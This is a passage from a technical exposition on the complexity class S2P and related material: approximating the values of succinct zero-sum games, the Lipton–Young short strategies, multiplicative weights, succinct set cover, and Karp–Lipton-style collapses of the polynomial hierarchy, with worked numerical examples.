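The algorithm of Hirsch and Volkovich needs a weaker hypothesis, that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can count approximately. Under this hypothesis, P^prS2P and S2P both equal P^NP. The hypothesis is still strong, since Aydınlıoğlu and colleagues showed that it implies exponential circuit lower bounds for problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle.

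The two classes differ relative to some oracle, and the proof needs no assumption. Let A be a set of strings that contains, for each length n, either at least two thirds or at most one third of the n-bit strings. Deciding which case holds for n is in BPP relative to A, because sampling solves it. The problem is therefore in S2P relative to A, because the protocol for BPP works with any oracle.

Now consider any polynomial-time algorithm that can ask NP questions about A. We simulate it with the membership of all n-bit strings initially undecided. When it asks a question, we check whether some way of deciding the remaining strings would make the answer "yes". If so, we choose an accepting certificate and fix the membership of only the strings that its verifier looks up, which are polynomially many. If not, the answer is "no". In both cases, our later decisions can't change the answer.

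When the algorithm stops, we have fixed only polynomially many of the 2^n strings, and its output can no longer change. If the output is "at least two thirds", we leave all the other n-bit strings out of A, and otherwise we put them all in, so the algorithm is wrong in both cases. We do this for every algorithm in turn, at lengths far enough apart that the constructions do not interfere, and obtain a single oracle relative to which P^NP does not contain S2P.

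## Estimating the value of a game too large to write down

The definition of S2P excludes every contest whose table has neither a column of 1s nor a row of 0s, but such a table can still give one prover an advantage. Suppose each prover names a number from 1 to 100 and the yes-prover wins only if the numbers match. No single number guarantees the no-prover a win, but picking at random wins 99 times out of 100. Game theory expresses this advantage as one number, the value of the game. Fortnow and colleagues proved that estimating the value of an exponentially large game whose payoffs are computed by a circuit is complete for promise-S2P.

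### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, two players choose their moves simultaneously, and whatever one gains the other loses. Here the yes-prover chooses a column, the no-prover chooses a row, and the number in the cell is the payoff to the yes-prover. Payoffs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In this game, the 1/2 could mean that the verifier tosses a fair coin:

| | y1 | y2 |
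|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 0 |
| z2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A yes-prover who commits to a single move can guarantee a payoff of only 0, and a no-prover who commits to z2 can keep the payoff to at most 1/2. Both do better with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move. If the yes-prover plays y1 with probability 1/3 and y2 with probability 2/3, the average payoff is 1/3 against either z1 or z2. If the no-prover plays z1 with probability 1/3 and z2 with probability 2/3, the average payoff is 1/3 against either y1 or y2. The yes-prover can therefore guarantee an average of 1/3 and the no-prover can prevent anything higher, so the value is 1/3.

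John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in every finite zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the lowest to which the other player can hold them. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing an optimal mixed strategy in advance, as long as the actual move stays secret. In matching pennies, a player who reveals the chosen side loses, but one who reveals only the plan to toss a fair coin still wins half the time. Against a known mixed strategy, some single move does at least as well as any mixture, so the opponent does not need to randomize.

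A table with a column of 1s has value 1, and a table with a row of 0s has value 0. Matching pennies has value 1/2, and the game of matching numbers from 1 to 100 has value 1/100.

Linear programming finds the value and a pair of optimal strategies in time polynomial in the size of the table. This is too slow for a game in which each player has 2^100 moves and a small circuit computes the payoff for any given row and column. Such a game is called a succinct zero-sum game. Even listing the probabilities in an optimal strategy can take too long. For example, when the provers match numbers from 1 to 2^100, the yes-prover's only optimal strategy gives every number probability 2^−100.

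### Nearly optimal strategies that fit in a message

A player who accepts a small loss can use a much shorter strategy. In the game with 2^100 numbers, a no-prover who picks at random from ten fixed numbers keeps the payoff to at most 1/10, which is within 0.1 of the value.

Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that every zero-sum game has short, near-optimal strategies. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c moves, a player can come within ε of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of k moves, possibly with repeats, for any k of at least ln(c)/(2ε²). Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently, and Fortnow and colleagues also credit earlier work by Ilan Newman.

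For c = 2^100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3,466 moves. To see why, draw 3,466 moves independently from the no-prover's optimal mixed strategy. Against any fixed yes-move, the average payoff of the optimal strategy is at most the value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over the list exceeds the value by 0.1 or more with probability at most

e^(−2 × 3,466 × 0.01) = e^(−69.32),

which is slightly less than 2^−100. By the union bound over the 2^100 yes-moves, some list stays within 0.1 of the value against all of them. The same argument works for the yes-prover. If each move has 100 bits, the list takes about 43 kilobytes.

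The length of the list grows with the logarithm of the number of moves the opponent has, and does not depend on how many the player has. Squaring the opponent's number of moves therefore only doubles the list. Halving the error makes the list four times as long.

A shorter list is enough if the player only needs one of its moves to succeed. Suppose the certificates are 64 bits long and the table of 0s and 1s has value at most 1/2. Each certificate drawn from the no-prover's optimal strategy loses to a fixed yes-certificate with probability at most 1/2, so 65 independent draws all lose to it with probability at most 2^−65. By a union bound over the 2^64 yes-certificates, there is a set of 65 no-certificates that is collectively irrefutable. By symmetry, the yes-prover has such a set if the value is at least 1/2. This gives another proof that every table has a small collectively irrefutable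 set on one side.

Short strategies also exist in games that are not zero-sum. The goal in these games is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012) cites a theorem of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta that every game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses uniformly from a short list of moves. With two players, N moves each and an error of ε, trying all lists finds such an equilibrium in about N^(log N/ε²) steps. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) gives a proof, generated with GPT-5.6 Sol, that, under two conjectures, no algorithm is much faster. For zero-sum games, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium much faster.

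### Why estimating the value is complete for promise-S2P

An instance of the estimation problem consists of a circuit C, a threshold u and a number k. It is a yes-instance if the value of C's game is at least u + 1/k and a no-instance if the value is at most u − 1/k. The number k is written in unary, as a string of k ones, so a polynomial-time algorithm may take time polynomial in k, and the error 1/k cannot be exponentially small in the input length.

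Every problem in promise-S2P reduces directly to this one. The reduction uses the contest's table as the game, with u = 1/2 and k = 3. The value is 1 on yes-instances and 0 on no-instances, so each falls on the correct side of the gap.

For the other direction, we need a one-exchange protocol for the estimation problem. Each prover sends a list of moves from the game. The verifier computes the payoff for every pair of moves, one from each list, and decides for the yes-prover if the average payoff is above u.

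Suppose that each side has 2^100 moves, u is 1/2 and 1/k is 0.2. If the value is at least 0.7, the yes-prover has a list of 3,466 moves whose average payoff is above 0.6 against every no-move. The average is then above 0.6 against any list of no-moves too, so the yes-prover's list is irrefutable. If the value is at most 0.3, the no-prover has a list of the same length that keeps the average payoff of every yes-move below 0.4, and this list is irrefutable for the same reason. The verifier evaluates the circuit about 12 million times. Fortnow and colleagues let each prover lose half of the 0.2 gap, but the argument still works if each loses nearly all of it, and lists of 867 moves are then enough.

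The protocol can fail when the value is too close to u. For example, in matching pennies with u = 1/2 and lists of three moves, each list contains either more heads or more tails, and the average payoff is above 1/2 exactly when both lists have the same majority. The contest between lists is then matching pennies again, so neither prover has an irrefutable list.

A few questions of this kind are enough to estimate the value by binary search. Each question is about the midpoint of the current interval, starting with the interval from 0 to 1, and uses 1/k = 0.05. A "yes" means that the value is above the midpoint minus 0.05, and a "no" means that it is below the midpoint plus 0.05, even if the question broke the promise. Each answer therefore leaves an interval 0.05 longer than half the previous one. After four questions the interval has length about 0.16, so its midpoint is within 0.08 of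 the value. Hirsch and Volkovich use binary search in the same way to estimate game values with an oracle for approximate counting.

Lipton and Young had already shown that estimating the value is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An algorithm can guess a list of moves for each player and check it against all opposing moves, which is a "there is, for all" question. The protocol of Fortnow and colleagues improves this bound by playing the two lists directly against each other. Their work also made the estimation problem the first natural complete problem for promise-S2P.

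### Provers and verifiers that toss coins

Short lists also explain why randomness adds no power to a single exchange. In a one-turn refereed game, each prover sends one message, possibly chosen at random, and the verifier (called a referee) may toss coins. On a yes-instance, the yes-prover must have a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever the no-prover sends, and on a no-instance the no-prover must have such a strategy against the yes-prover. This definition allows tables that S2P excludes. Suppose each prover picks one of four numbers and the yes-prover wins if they match. The value is 1/4, so the game qualifies as a no-instance, although each of the no-prover's messages loses to one of the yes-prover's and S2P requires a message that always wins.

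Ghosh and Watrous (2020) recount in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* that RG(1), the class of problems with such games, equals S2P. One way to prove this is to have each prover append a string of coin tosses to its certificate and have the verifier use the bitwise sum of the two strings as its random bits, as in the protocol for BPP. If the honest prover draws its string uniformly at random, the sum is uniformly random whatever the opponent sends, so the honest prover still wins with probability at least 2/3. The verifier is now deterministic, and the game has value at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

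The provers can then replace their random choices with lists of moves. If the certificates and coin strings have 100 bits each, every move has 200 bits, and a list of 2,496 moves comes within 1/6 of the value. The honest prover's list therefore keeps the average on the correct side of 1/2, which makes it irrefutable. Russell and Sundaram's theorem on verifiers that toss coins required a single certificate that wins with high probability against every reply. Here the honest prover may need to mix many certificates, none of which has that property.

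If the verifier ignores the no-prover's certificate, this argument gives another proof that MA is in S2P, in which the no-prover contributes only its coin string.

Allowing more messages makes these games much more powerful. Gutoski and Wu (2012), in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, write RG(k) for games in which the verifier exchanges at most k messages with each prover. In RG(2), the verifier sends each prover a question and the provers reply. Feige and Kilian proved that this class equals PSPACE. They also proved that the class with polynomially many messages equals EXP, which exactly characterised the interactive version that Russell and Sundaram had left open. Feige and Kilian counted rounds instead of messages, so their papers call the PSPACE class RG(1).

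*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys games in which two players take polynomially many turns and see each other's moves. These games capture exactly PSPACE. If the verifier can instead relay messages privately, the players have to use mixed strategies, as they do in a simultaneous exchange.

### Learning good strategies by playing

The list protocol needs all-powerful provers to find the lists. Fortnow and colleagues find near-optimal strategies in ZPP^NP by playing the game many times with the multiplicative weights rule, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had analysed.

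Every row starts with weight 1. In each round, the no-prover plays each row with probability proportional to its weight, and the yes-prover replies with the column that has the highest average payoff against this mixture. The rule then multiplies the weight of each row by β^p, where p is the row's payoff against that column and β is a constant below 1. Rows that do badly become less likely. Here are four rounds of matching pennies with β = 1/2, where the yes-prover wins if the sides match and ties go to heads:

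| Round | No-prover's chance of heads | Yes-prover's reply | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 |

Averaged over the four rounds, the no-prover plays heads with probability 5/12, which limits the payoff to at most 7/12. The yes-prover's replies are half heads and half tails, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1/2. So the value lies between 1/2 and 7/12. A β closer to 1 changes the weights more gently and brings the upper bound closer to 1/2.

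In general, let A be the average payoff over all T rounds. The no-prover's average mixture holds every column to at most A, because in each round the yes-prover's reply earned at least as much as that column would have. Freund and Schapire proved that, for a suitable β, the no-prover's average loss is at most ε more than that of the best single row against the same replies, where

ε = 3√(ln n / T)

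and n is the number of rows. Every row therefore pays at least A − ε on average against the yes-prover's replies. So the value lies between A − ε and A, and both average strategies are within ε of optimal. With 2^100 rows and ε = 0.1, this takes 62,384 rounds, and β is about 0.955.

There are too many row weights to store, 2^100 of them, but each depends only on the yes-prover's earlier replies. A list of 62,384 replies of 100 bits each takes less than 800 kilobytes, and the circuit can compute any row's weight from it.

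We can draw a row from the current mixture by giving each row a number of tickets proportional to its weight and picking a ticket uniformly at random. After two rounds with β = 1/2, a row that has lost twice holds one ticket, a row that has lost once holds two, and a row that has never lost holds four. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a given row holds a given ticket, so a valid pair of row and ticket is like a satisfying assignment. The uniform sampler of Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank can therefore use an NP oracle to draw a valid pair at random, and the row in that pair has the correct probability.

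The yes-prover's best reply is harder to find, because it depends on an average over all 2^100 rows. The algorithm draws a sample of rows and finds the column with the highest average payoff against the sample. With 20,000 rows, the probability that any of the 2^100 columns has a sample average more than 0.05 from its true average is below 10^−13. The algorithm finds the highest sample average by binary search, using about 15 NP queries, and then uses 100 more to find the bits of a column that attains it. The true average payoff of this reply is then within 0.1 of the best possible. An error of σ in the replies adds at most σ to the error of the final strategies.

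For a final error of δ, Fortnow and colleagues set σ to δ/12 and use enough rounds to make ε equal σ. With 2^100 rows and δ = 0.1, this takes about nine million rounds. The number of rounds is polynomial in the length of the moves and in 1/δ, and they did not try to make it small.

Up to this point, an unlucky sample could lead to a wrong result. The algorithm removes this possibility with a final check. It turns the no-prover's average strategy into a list by sampling, takes the yes-prover's replies as the other list, and estimates the value as a number u. It then asks the NP oracle two questions:

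- Does some column have an average payoff above u + δ/2 against the no-prover's list?
- Does some row have an average payoff below u − δ/2 against the yes-prover's list?

If both answers are no, the no-prover's list proves that the value is at most u + δ/2, and the yes-prover's list proves that it is at least u − δ/2. The algorithm then outputs u and both lists. Otherwise it gives no answer. Cai's hashing-based algorithm also decides the promise version of the estimation problem but does not output near-optimal strategies.

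### Older results as games

The table of an S2P problem has value 1 or 0, so estimating the value to within 1/4 decides the problem. This gives another proof of Cai's theorem. Fortnow and colleagues also choose suitable games to rederive two 1996 results of Bshouty and colleagues.

If SAT has small circuits, a ZPP^NP algorithm can find them. In the corresponding game, the no-prover names a circuit meant to find satisfying assignments, and the yes-prover names a formula and an assignment. The payoff is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula but the circuit fails to find one that does. If SAT has small circuits, the row for some circuit is all 0s, because a correct circuit for SAT can be used to find a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time. The value is then 0, and the algorithm returns a list of circuits such that, for any satisfiable formula, at least three quarters of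 them find a satisfying assignment. Running all of them on a formula and checking their outputs decides whether it is satisfiable.

The other result is a way to replace a circuit C with a smaller one that computes the same function. One player names a circuit of some fixed size, the other names an input, and the first player wins if the circuit agrees with C on that input. If an equivalent circuit of that size exists, the algorithm returns a short list of circuits such that, on each input, most of them agree with C. Their majority vote is then a single circuit equivalent to C. If C has n input bits and its smallest equivalent has size s, the algorithm finds an equivalent circuit of size O(ns + n log n).

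This game also helps repair the protocol for circuit replacement that failed earlier in the report. The no-prover in that protocol lacked a short list of inputs such that every smaller circuit errs on at least one.

Lipton and Young showed that such lists exist when the circuits are small enough, and called them anti-checkers. For large n, if every circuit equivalent to C has size at least 27ns, there are 9s inputs such that every circuit of size s errs on at least a sixth of them. If there were no such inputs, then by the minimax theorem some mixture of size-s circuits would agree with C on each input with probability well above 1/2. The majority vote of O(n) circuits from this mixture would then agree with C on all 2^n inputs and be smaller than the smallest circuit equivalent to C, which is impossible.

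The protocol therefore works for the promise problem in which C either has an equivalent circuit of size s or has none smaller than 27ns. The yes-prover sends a circuit and the no-prover sends a list of 9s inputs. The version without a gap may still be harder, because this argument fails when the smallest equivalent circuit has size s + 1.

### Exact values and relative errors

Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor proved in 1995 that computing the exact value of a succinct zero-sum game is EXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can do it, because EXP is provably larger than P. Fortnow and colleagues give another proof of this hardness result, which also shows why allowing a small error changes the difficulty so much.

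Take a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with fixed inputs and m wires. The yes-prover has two moves for each wire, claiming that it carries 1 or that it carries 0. The no-prover's moves challenge these claims, and the payoffs are −1, 0 and 1. The yes-prover loses on average against some challenge if it does any of the following:

- gives some wires more total probability than others;
- makes a false claim about an input;
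- claims that the output is 0;
- claims that a gate outputs 1 when its own claims about the gate's inputs do not support this.

If the circuit outputs 1, the yes-prover can choose one of the m wires uniformly at random and make the true claim about it, and no challenge gives a negative average payoff. If the circuit outputs 0, every mixture loses to some challenge, so the value is negative. However, a yes-prover who lies only about the output wire loses just 1/m on average. With 2^100 wires, the value is at least 0 if the circuit outputs 1 and between −2^−100 and 0 if it outputs 0, so an estimate with an error of 0.1 is too coarse to determine the output.

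Estimating the value with a small relative error is also harder than estimating it with a small additive error. An estimate within 50% of the true value, for example, is 0 exactly when the value is 0. Any question of the form "for all z there is a y such that a quick check succeeds" defines a game in which the no-prover chooses the row z, the yes-prover chooses the column y, and the entry is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the answer is no, some row is all 0s and the value is 0. If the answer is yes, every row contains a 1, so a yes-prover with 100-bit moves who picks uniformly at random guarantees at least 2^−100. The estimate therefore answers any Π2P question.

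Fortnow and colleagues conclude that if Σ2P algorithms could estimate game values within a constant relative error, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Since promise-S2P lies in the second level, the result is evidence that relative estimates are strictly harder than additive ones. Their best upper bound is PSPACE, which follows from a parallel algorithm by Michael Luby and Noam Nisan for a type of linear program. They leave open whether the problem lies anywhere in the polynomial hierarchy.

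It is not known whether additive estimates require randomness. A P^NP algorithm for them would solve a complete problem for promise-S2P, so it would prove that S2P equals P^NP, which implies a circuit lower bound for EXP^NP.

### Covering everything with a few sets

Fortnow and colleagues also found a complete problem for promise-S2P that does not involve games, a succinct version of set cover. The set cover problem is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that every element belongs to at least one chosen set. In the succinct version, strings of bits represent the sets and elements, and a small circuit determines whether a given element belongs to a given set. If elements have n bits, the promise is that either k sets cover everything or every cover needs at least about k·n/log₂ n sets.

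This is as hard as promise-S2P, because we can treat each yes-certificate as the set of no-certificates it beats. If the yes-prover has an irrefutable certificate, its set covers all the no-certificates. If the no-prover has one, no set contains it, so no cover exists.

In the protocol for the problem, the yes-prover sends k sets and the no-prover sends a list of elements. The yes-prover wins if the sets cover every element on the list. If some k sets cover everything, they are an irrefutable certificate for the yes-prover. Otherwise, the no-prover needs a single list that no k sets cover.

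Suppose elements have 256 bits, sets have 100-bit names, k is 10, and every cover needs more than 320 sets. Then some element is missed by at least 1/256 of all groups of ten sets. Otherwise, 32 randomly chosen groups would all miss a given element with probability below (1/256)^32 = 2^−256. By the union bound over the 2^256 elements, some choice of 32 groups would then cover everything with at most 320 sets, which contradicts the promise.

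The no-prover puts this element on the list and discards the groups that miss it. The same argument applies to the groups that remain, so each new element removes at least 1/256 of them. There are at most 2^1,000 groups at the start, so none are left after about 177,100 elements. Every group of ten sets then misses some element on the list, so the list is an irrefutable certificate.

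## Turning small circuits for SAT into a one-exchange protocol

If SAT has small circuits, every problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy has a one-exchange protocol in which one prover sends such a circuit, and the whole hierarchy equals S2P. Most researchers believe that some problems in the second level have no one-exchange protocol.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy collapses if SAT has small circuits. Hirsch and Volkovich note that Karp and Lipton credited Michael Sipser with bringing the collapse down to the second level.

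The assumption that SAT has small circuits is weaker than P = NP. If SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, circuits of polynomial size can simulate it. But small circuits might exist without any efficient way to find them, and SAT would then still have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, so they take the theorem as evidence that SAT has no small circuits. Nobody has proved this directly, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. *Separating Circuits* (2021) notes that almost all Boolean functions need circuits of exponential size, yet no one has found an explicit problem in NP that needs more than polynomial size. Even if SAT needs large circuits, the hierarchy could still collapse for another reason, such as NP = coNP.

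### Getting an assignment out of a circuit

We can use a circuit that decides satisfiability to find a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time, as an algorithm with an NP oracle does. A formula with 100 variables takes 100 runs.

If the formula is satisfiable and the circuit is correct, the result is a satisfying assignment. A faulty circuit may produce an assignment that fails, but we can detect this by plugging it into the formula. Used in this way, a circuit can err only by missing an assignment that exists. Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta, in *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*, point out that the formula and a satisfying assignment for it form a short certificate of such an error. Whether a given circuit errs on some formula of length n is therefore an NP question.

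### Sengupta's protocol

A Π2P question asks whether for every s there is a z such that a quick check succeeds. By Cook's theorem, we can write "there is a z such that the check succeeds" as a formula φ(x,s), which an efficient procedure computes from x and s. The question becomes whether φ(x,s) is satisfiable for every s. Samik Sengupta's protocol works as follows:

1. The yes-prover sends a circuit C.
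2. The no-prover sends a string s.
3. The verifier computes φ(x,s) and uses C to build an assignment, one variable at a time. It decides for the yes-prover if the assignment satisfies φ(x,s), and for the no-prover otherwise.

On a yes-instance, every φ(x,s) is satisfiable, so a correct circuit for SAT finds a satisfying assignment whichever s the no-prover sends. The circuit is therefore an irrefutable certificate. On a no-instance, φ(x,s₀) is unsatisfiable for some s₀. No circuit can produce a satisfying assignment for it, so s₀ is irrefutable. The proof uses the assumption that SAT has small circuits only for yes-instances, where it guarantees that a correct circuit is short enough to send.

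Suppose the formulas have 1,000 bits and 100 variables, and a circuit with a million gates decides satisfiability at that length. Each gate takes 44 bits to describe, 4 for its function and 20 for each of its two inputs. The yes-prover's certificate is 5.5 megabytes, and the verifier evaluates about 100 million gates.

Cai traces the idea to John Hopcroft's 1981 proof of the Karp–Lipton theorem. Hopcroft's Σ2P algorithm guesses a circuit and checks it against every s, which amounts to a contest where the no-prover sees the circuit before choosing s. Sengupta noticed that the no-prover gains nothing by seeing the circuit first, because the same s₀ defeats every circuit, unlike in the failed protocol for replacing a circuit with a smaller one.

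### A small example

Let s have two bits, s₁ and s₂, and let the formula be

(a or b) and (s₁ or not-a) and (s₂ or not-b).

If s₁ is 1, setting a to true and b to false satisfies the formula, and if s₂ is 1, the opposite choice does. If s = 00, the last two clauses force a and b to be false. This violates the first clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the correct answer is no.

The no-prover sends 00. A dishonest yes-prover can send any circuit at all, but the verifier asks it only whether a can be true and then whether b can be true:

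| Circuit's answer for a | Circuit's answer for b | Assignment | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a true, b true | (s₁ or not-a) |
| yes | no | a true, b false | (s₁ or not-a) |
| no | yes | a false, b true | (s₂ or not-b) |
| no | no | a false, b false | (a or b) |

Adding a third variable to the first clause makes it (a or b or c). Setting c to true, and a and b to false, satisfies the formula for every s, so this is a yes-instance. With s = 00, a correct circuit answers "no" for a, "no" for b and "yes" for c, and the resulting assignment passes. A yes-prover who sends a circuit that always answers "yes" can lose even though the answer is yes, because that circuit sets all three variables to true, which works only for s = 11.

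### From one level to the whole hierarchy

The protocol puts Π2P inside S2P. Since S2P is closed under complement, it also contains Σ2P. S2P lies in both classes, so all three are equal. For a Σ2P question, the provers swap roles and the no-prover sends the circuit.

In a third-level question of the form "there is a u such that for all s there is a z", the part after u is a Π2P question, so we can rewrite it as "there is a y such that for all t". The two "there is" parts merge into one, which leaves a Σ2P question. Repeating this step brings every higher level down to the second, so the polynomial hierarchy equals S2P.

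### What the verifier does not have to trust

The verifier only checks one assignment for one formula. It does not need to check that the circuit is correct on every formula, and it could not, since there are exponentially many. Errors on formulas unrelated to x do no harm, so the yes-prover's circuit only has to find a satisfying assignment for each φ(x,s) and need not solve SAT in general.

Without the final check, the verifier would accept the circuit's bare "yes", and a prover could win every contest by sending a circuit that always answers "yes". Accepting a bare "no" would fail too. Suppose the question is whether some φ(x,s) is unsatisfiable, and the yes-prover sends s along with a circuit meant to confirm this. A circuit that always answers "no" would win. A circuit can support a claim that a formula is satisfiable but not a claim that it is unsatisfiable, so the prover who needs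 satisfiable formulas must send the circuit.

The provers are all-powerful, so the circuit doesn't have to be efficient to find, but its size must be polynomial. If φ(x,s) has n³ bits and SAT circuits for m-bit formulas have m² gates, the yes-prover needs a circuit with n⁶ gates, which is polynomial. If SAT circuits had m^(log m) gates, the certificate would be too long for S2P.

### How a simple proof gave the strongest collapse

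In the 1990s, the strongest known collapse of the polynomial hierarchy from small SAT circuits was to ZPP^NP. It follows from the circuit-learning algorithm of Bshouty and colleagues, and Köbler and Watanabe also proved it. Once the learning algorithm has a correct circuit C for SAT, it can settle a Π2P question with one more query, which asks whether there is an s for which C fails to find a satisfying assignment for φ(x,s).

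Sengupta's protocol avoids the learning because a prover supplies the circuit. Until Cai proved that S2P lies in ZPP^NP, neither Sengupta's collapse to S2P nor the older collapse to ZPP^NP was known to imply the other. His theorem made Sengupta's the strongest collapse known at the time. Lipton (2010), in *a problem with proving problems are hard*, called it a "huge improvement" on the original theorem. Cai proved a self-contained sampling lemma partly to avoid the circularity of taking the sampling from the papers that proved the older collapse.

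Researchers have since improved the collapse to classes smaller than S2P, in several cases by letting certificates depend only on the input's length. Cai cites work from the 1980s that gives an oracle relative to which the collapse cannot be improved to P^NP, so no argument that works with every oracle can reach P^NP.

Stronger assumptions give deeper collapses. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* cites the result that if PSPACE or EXP has small circuits, that class equals MA, which lies inside S2P. Under this assumption, the class has interactive proofs in which small circuits can compute the provers' strategies. Merlin sends those circuits, and Arthur queries them. One prover is enough because the circuits can prove a "no" answer as well as a "yes".

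### Short refutations instead of circuits

A weaker assumption, written NP ⊆ coNP/poly, is that unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations if the verifier also receives advice. Advice is a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. With the right advice, the verifier accepts some refutation for every unsatisfiable formula and none for any satisfiable formula. A small circuit for SAT would serve as this advice, since the verifier could run it.

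Chee Yap showed in 1983 that this assumption collapses the hierarchy to its third level. Cai, Chakaravarthy, Hemaspaandra and Ogihara, in *Competing provers yield improved Karp-Lipton collapse results* (2005), improved the collapse to S2^NP, the version of S2P in which the verifier has an NP oracle.

A protocol for the third level shows what the oracle is for. The question is whether there is a y such that φ(x,y,s) is satisfiable for every s. The yes-prover sends y and an advice string, and the no-prover sends an advice string. The verifier then makes these queries:

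- For each advice string, does some satisfiable formula have an accepted refutation? If so, the verifier discards that string.
- Is there an s for which φ(x,y,s) has an accepted refutation under either remaining string? If so, the no-prover wins. Otherwise, the yes-prover wins.

On a yes-instance, the yes-prover sends a y that makes every φ(x,y,s) satisfiable, so no advice that passes the first test can refute any of them. On a no-instance, every y leaves some φ(x,y,s) unsatisfiable, and the no-prover's correct advice refutes that formula.

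The oracle cannot be dropped simply by imitating Sengupta, with the yes-prover sending advice and the no-prover sending s with a refutation of φ(x,s). Ben Daniel's *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) explains why this kind of argument fails. The yes-prover can send advice that makes the verifier reject every refutation. With this advice the verifier never accepts a refutation of a satisfiable formula, so the advice passes any test for false refutations and the yes-prover wins on every input. Ruling out such advice means checking that every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation the verifier accepts, which is itself a Π2P question. Sengupta's protocol avoids this problem because the yes-prover loses if its circuit finds no satisfying assignment.

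If NP lies in (NP ∩ coNP)/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses further, to the version of S2P whose verifier has an oracle for a problem in NP ∩ coNP. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2005) describe an application in *Open Questions in the Theory of Semifeasible Computation*. Suppose that whenever a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine outputs at most two different solutions, another such machine can narrow them down to one. Given two formulas, the first machine can output whichever are satisfiable, and the second then picks one of those, if there are any. Earlier work had shown that such a selector puts NP in (NP ∩ coNP)/poly, so the hierarchy collapses.

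### When a second query adds nothing

Deciding whether one formula is satisfiable and another is unsatisfiable seems to take two NP queries. Jim Kadin showed in 1988 that if one query could always replace two, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Buhrman and Fortnow later improved the collapse to BPP^NP. They also proved that, under the same assumption, for each length n either unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations or SAT has a circuit of size n^k for some fixed k. But they could not tell which case held.

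Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta showed that if SAT has no circuit of size n^(k+2) at length n, there is a polynomial-size list of satisfiable formulas such that every circuit of size n^k fails on at least one of them. The list is evidence that no circuit of size n^k solves SAT, and a single NP query can check it. They build the list one formula at a time. At each step, they draw 36n random circuits of size n^k from those that succeed on every formula so far and combine them by majority vote. The combined circuit is too small to solve SAT, so it fails on some satisfiable formula. With high probability, at least a third of the remaining circuits also fail on that formula, and adding it to the list eliminates them. If circuits have million-bit descriptions, about 1.7 million formulas are enough.

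With this lemma, they first showed that Σ2P equals Π2P under the one-query assumption. Every problem in the hierarchy then has two families of formulas. On a yes-instance, some formula φ(y) is unsatisfiable and every ρ(z) is satisfiable, and on a no-instance it is the other way round. Each prover names a formula that it claims is unsatisfiable and adds either a refutation or a circuit for SAT:

- A valid refutation wins. The provers cannot both have one, because only one family contains an unsatisfiable formula.
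- An invalid refutation loses to a circuit.
- If both send circuits, the verifier runs the yes-prover's circuit on ρ(z), and the yes-prover wins if it finds a satisfying assignment.

If refutations exist at this length, the honest prover sends one. Otherwise it sends a correct circuit. On a yes-instance, this circuit finds a satisfying assignment for every ρ(z). On a no-instance, the no-prover names a z for which ρ(z) is unsatisfiable, so no circuit can find a satisfying assignment. The polynomial hierarchy therefore collapses to S2P.

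Rahul Tripathi obtained the same collapse from the assumption that zero-error randomized algorithms gain nothing from a second query. Chang and Purini, in *Amplifying ZPP^SAT[1] and the Two Queries Problem*, lowered the collapse further, to the problems that such algorithms solve with one query while answering with probability slightly above 1/2. From Kadin's original assumption, they also reach one-query algorithms, but these answer with probability slightly below 1/2.

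### Ruling out one pattern of answers

Ben Daniel starts from an assumption that gives much less information about each formula. The assumption is that an efficient algorithm can take k formulas and name one wrong pattern of yes/no answers. For three formulas, the algorithm might rule out "yes, yes, no", which leaves seven of the eight possible patterns. The larger k is, the less this reveals. Sivakumar had shown that SAT has an efficient randomized algorithm if k is about log n for formulas of length n. Ben Daniel lets k grow like (log n)^d for a fixed d and gets a randomized algorithm that runs in time 2^(O((log n)^d)). For d = 2, ignoring constants, this is n^10 for formulas of 1,024 bits and n^20 for formulas of about a million bits. The exponent keeps growing with n, so the running time outgrows every polynomial.

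The assumption also implies that NP lies in coNP/poly, so the hierarchy equals S2^NP. Ben Daniel then replaces the verifier's NP oracle with a search for satisfying assignments that uses advice from the provers. Each prover sends lists of random seeds along with its certificate. A seed adds random constraints to a circuit's inputs. If the circuit is satisfiable, these constraints leave exactly one satisfying assignment with probability at least 3/16, and the search can then find it. For circuits with 1,000-bit descriptions, some list of 16,016 seeds, about 6 megabytes, works for every satisfiable circuit.

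Whenever the original verifier would query the oracle, the new verifier runs the search with each prover's seeds and answers "satisfiable" if either search finds an assignment that passes the check. Bad seeds cannot produce a false assignment that passes, and they do not affect the search that uses the other prover's seeds. All the answers are therefore correct if at least one prover sends good seeds.

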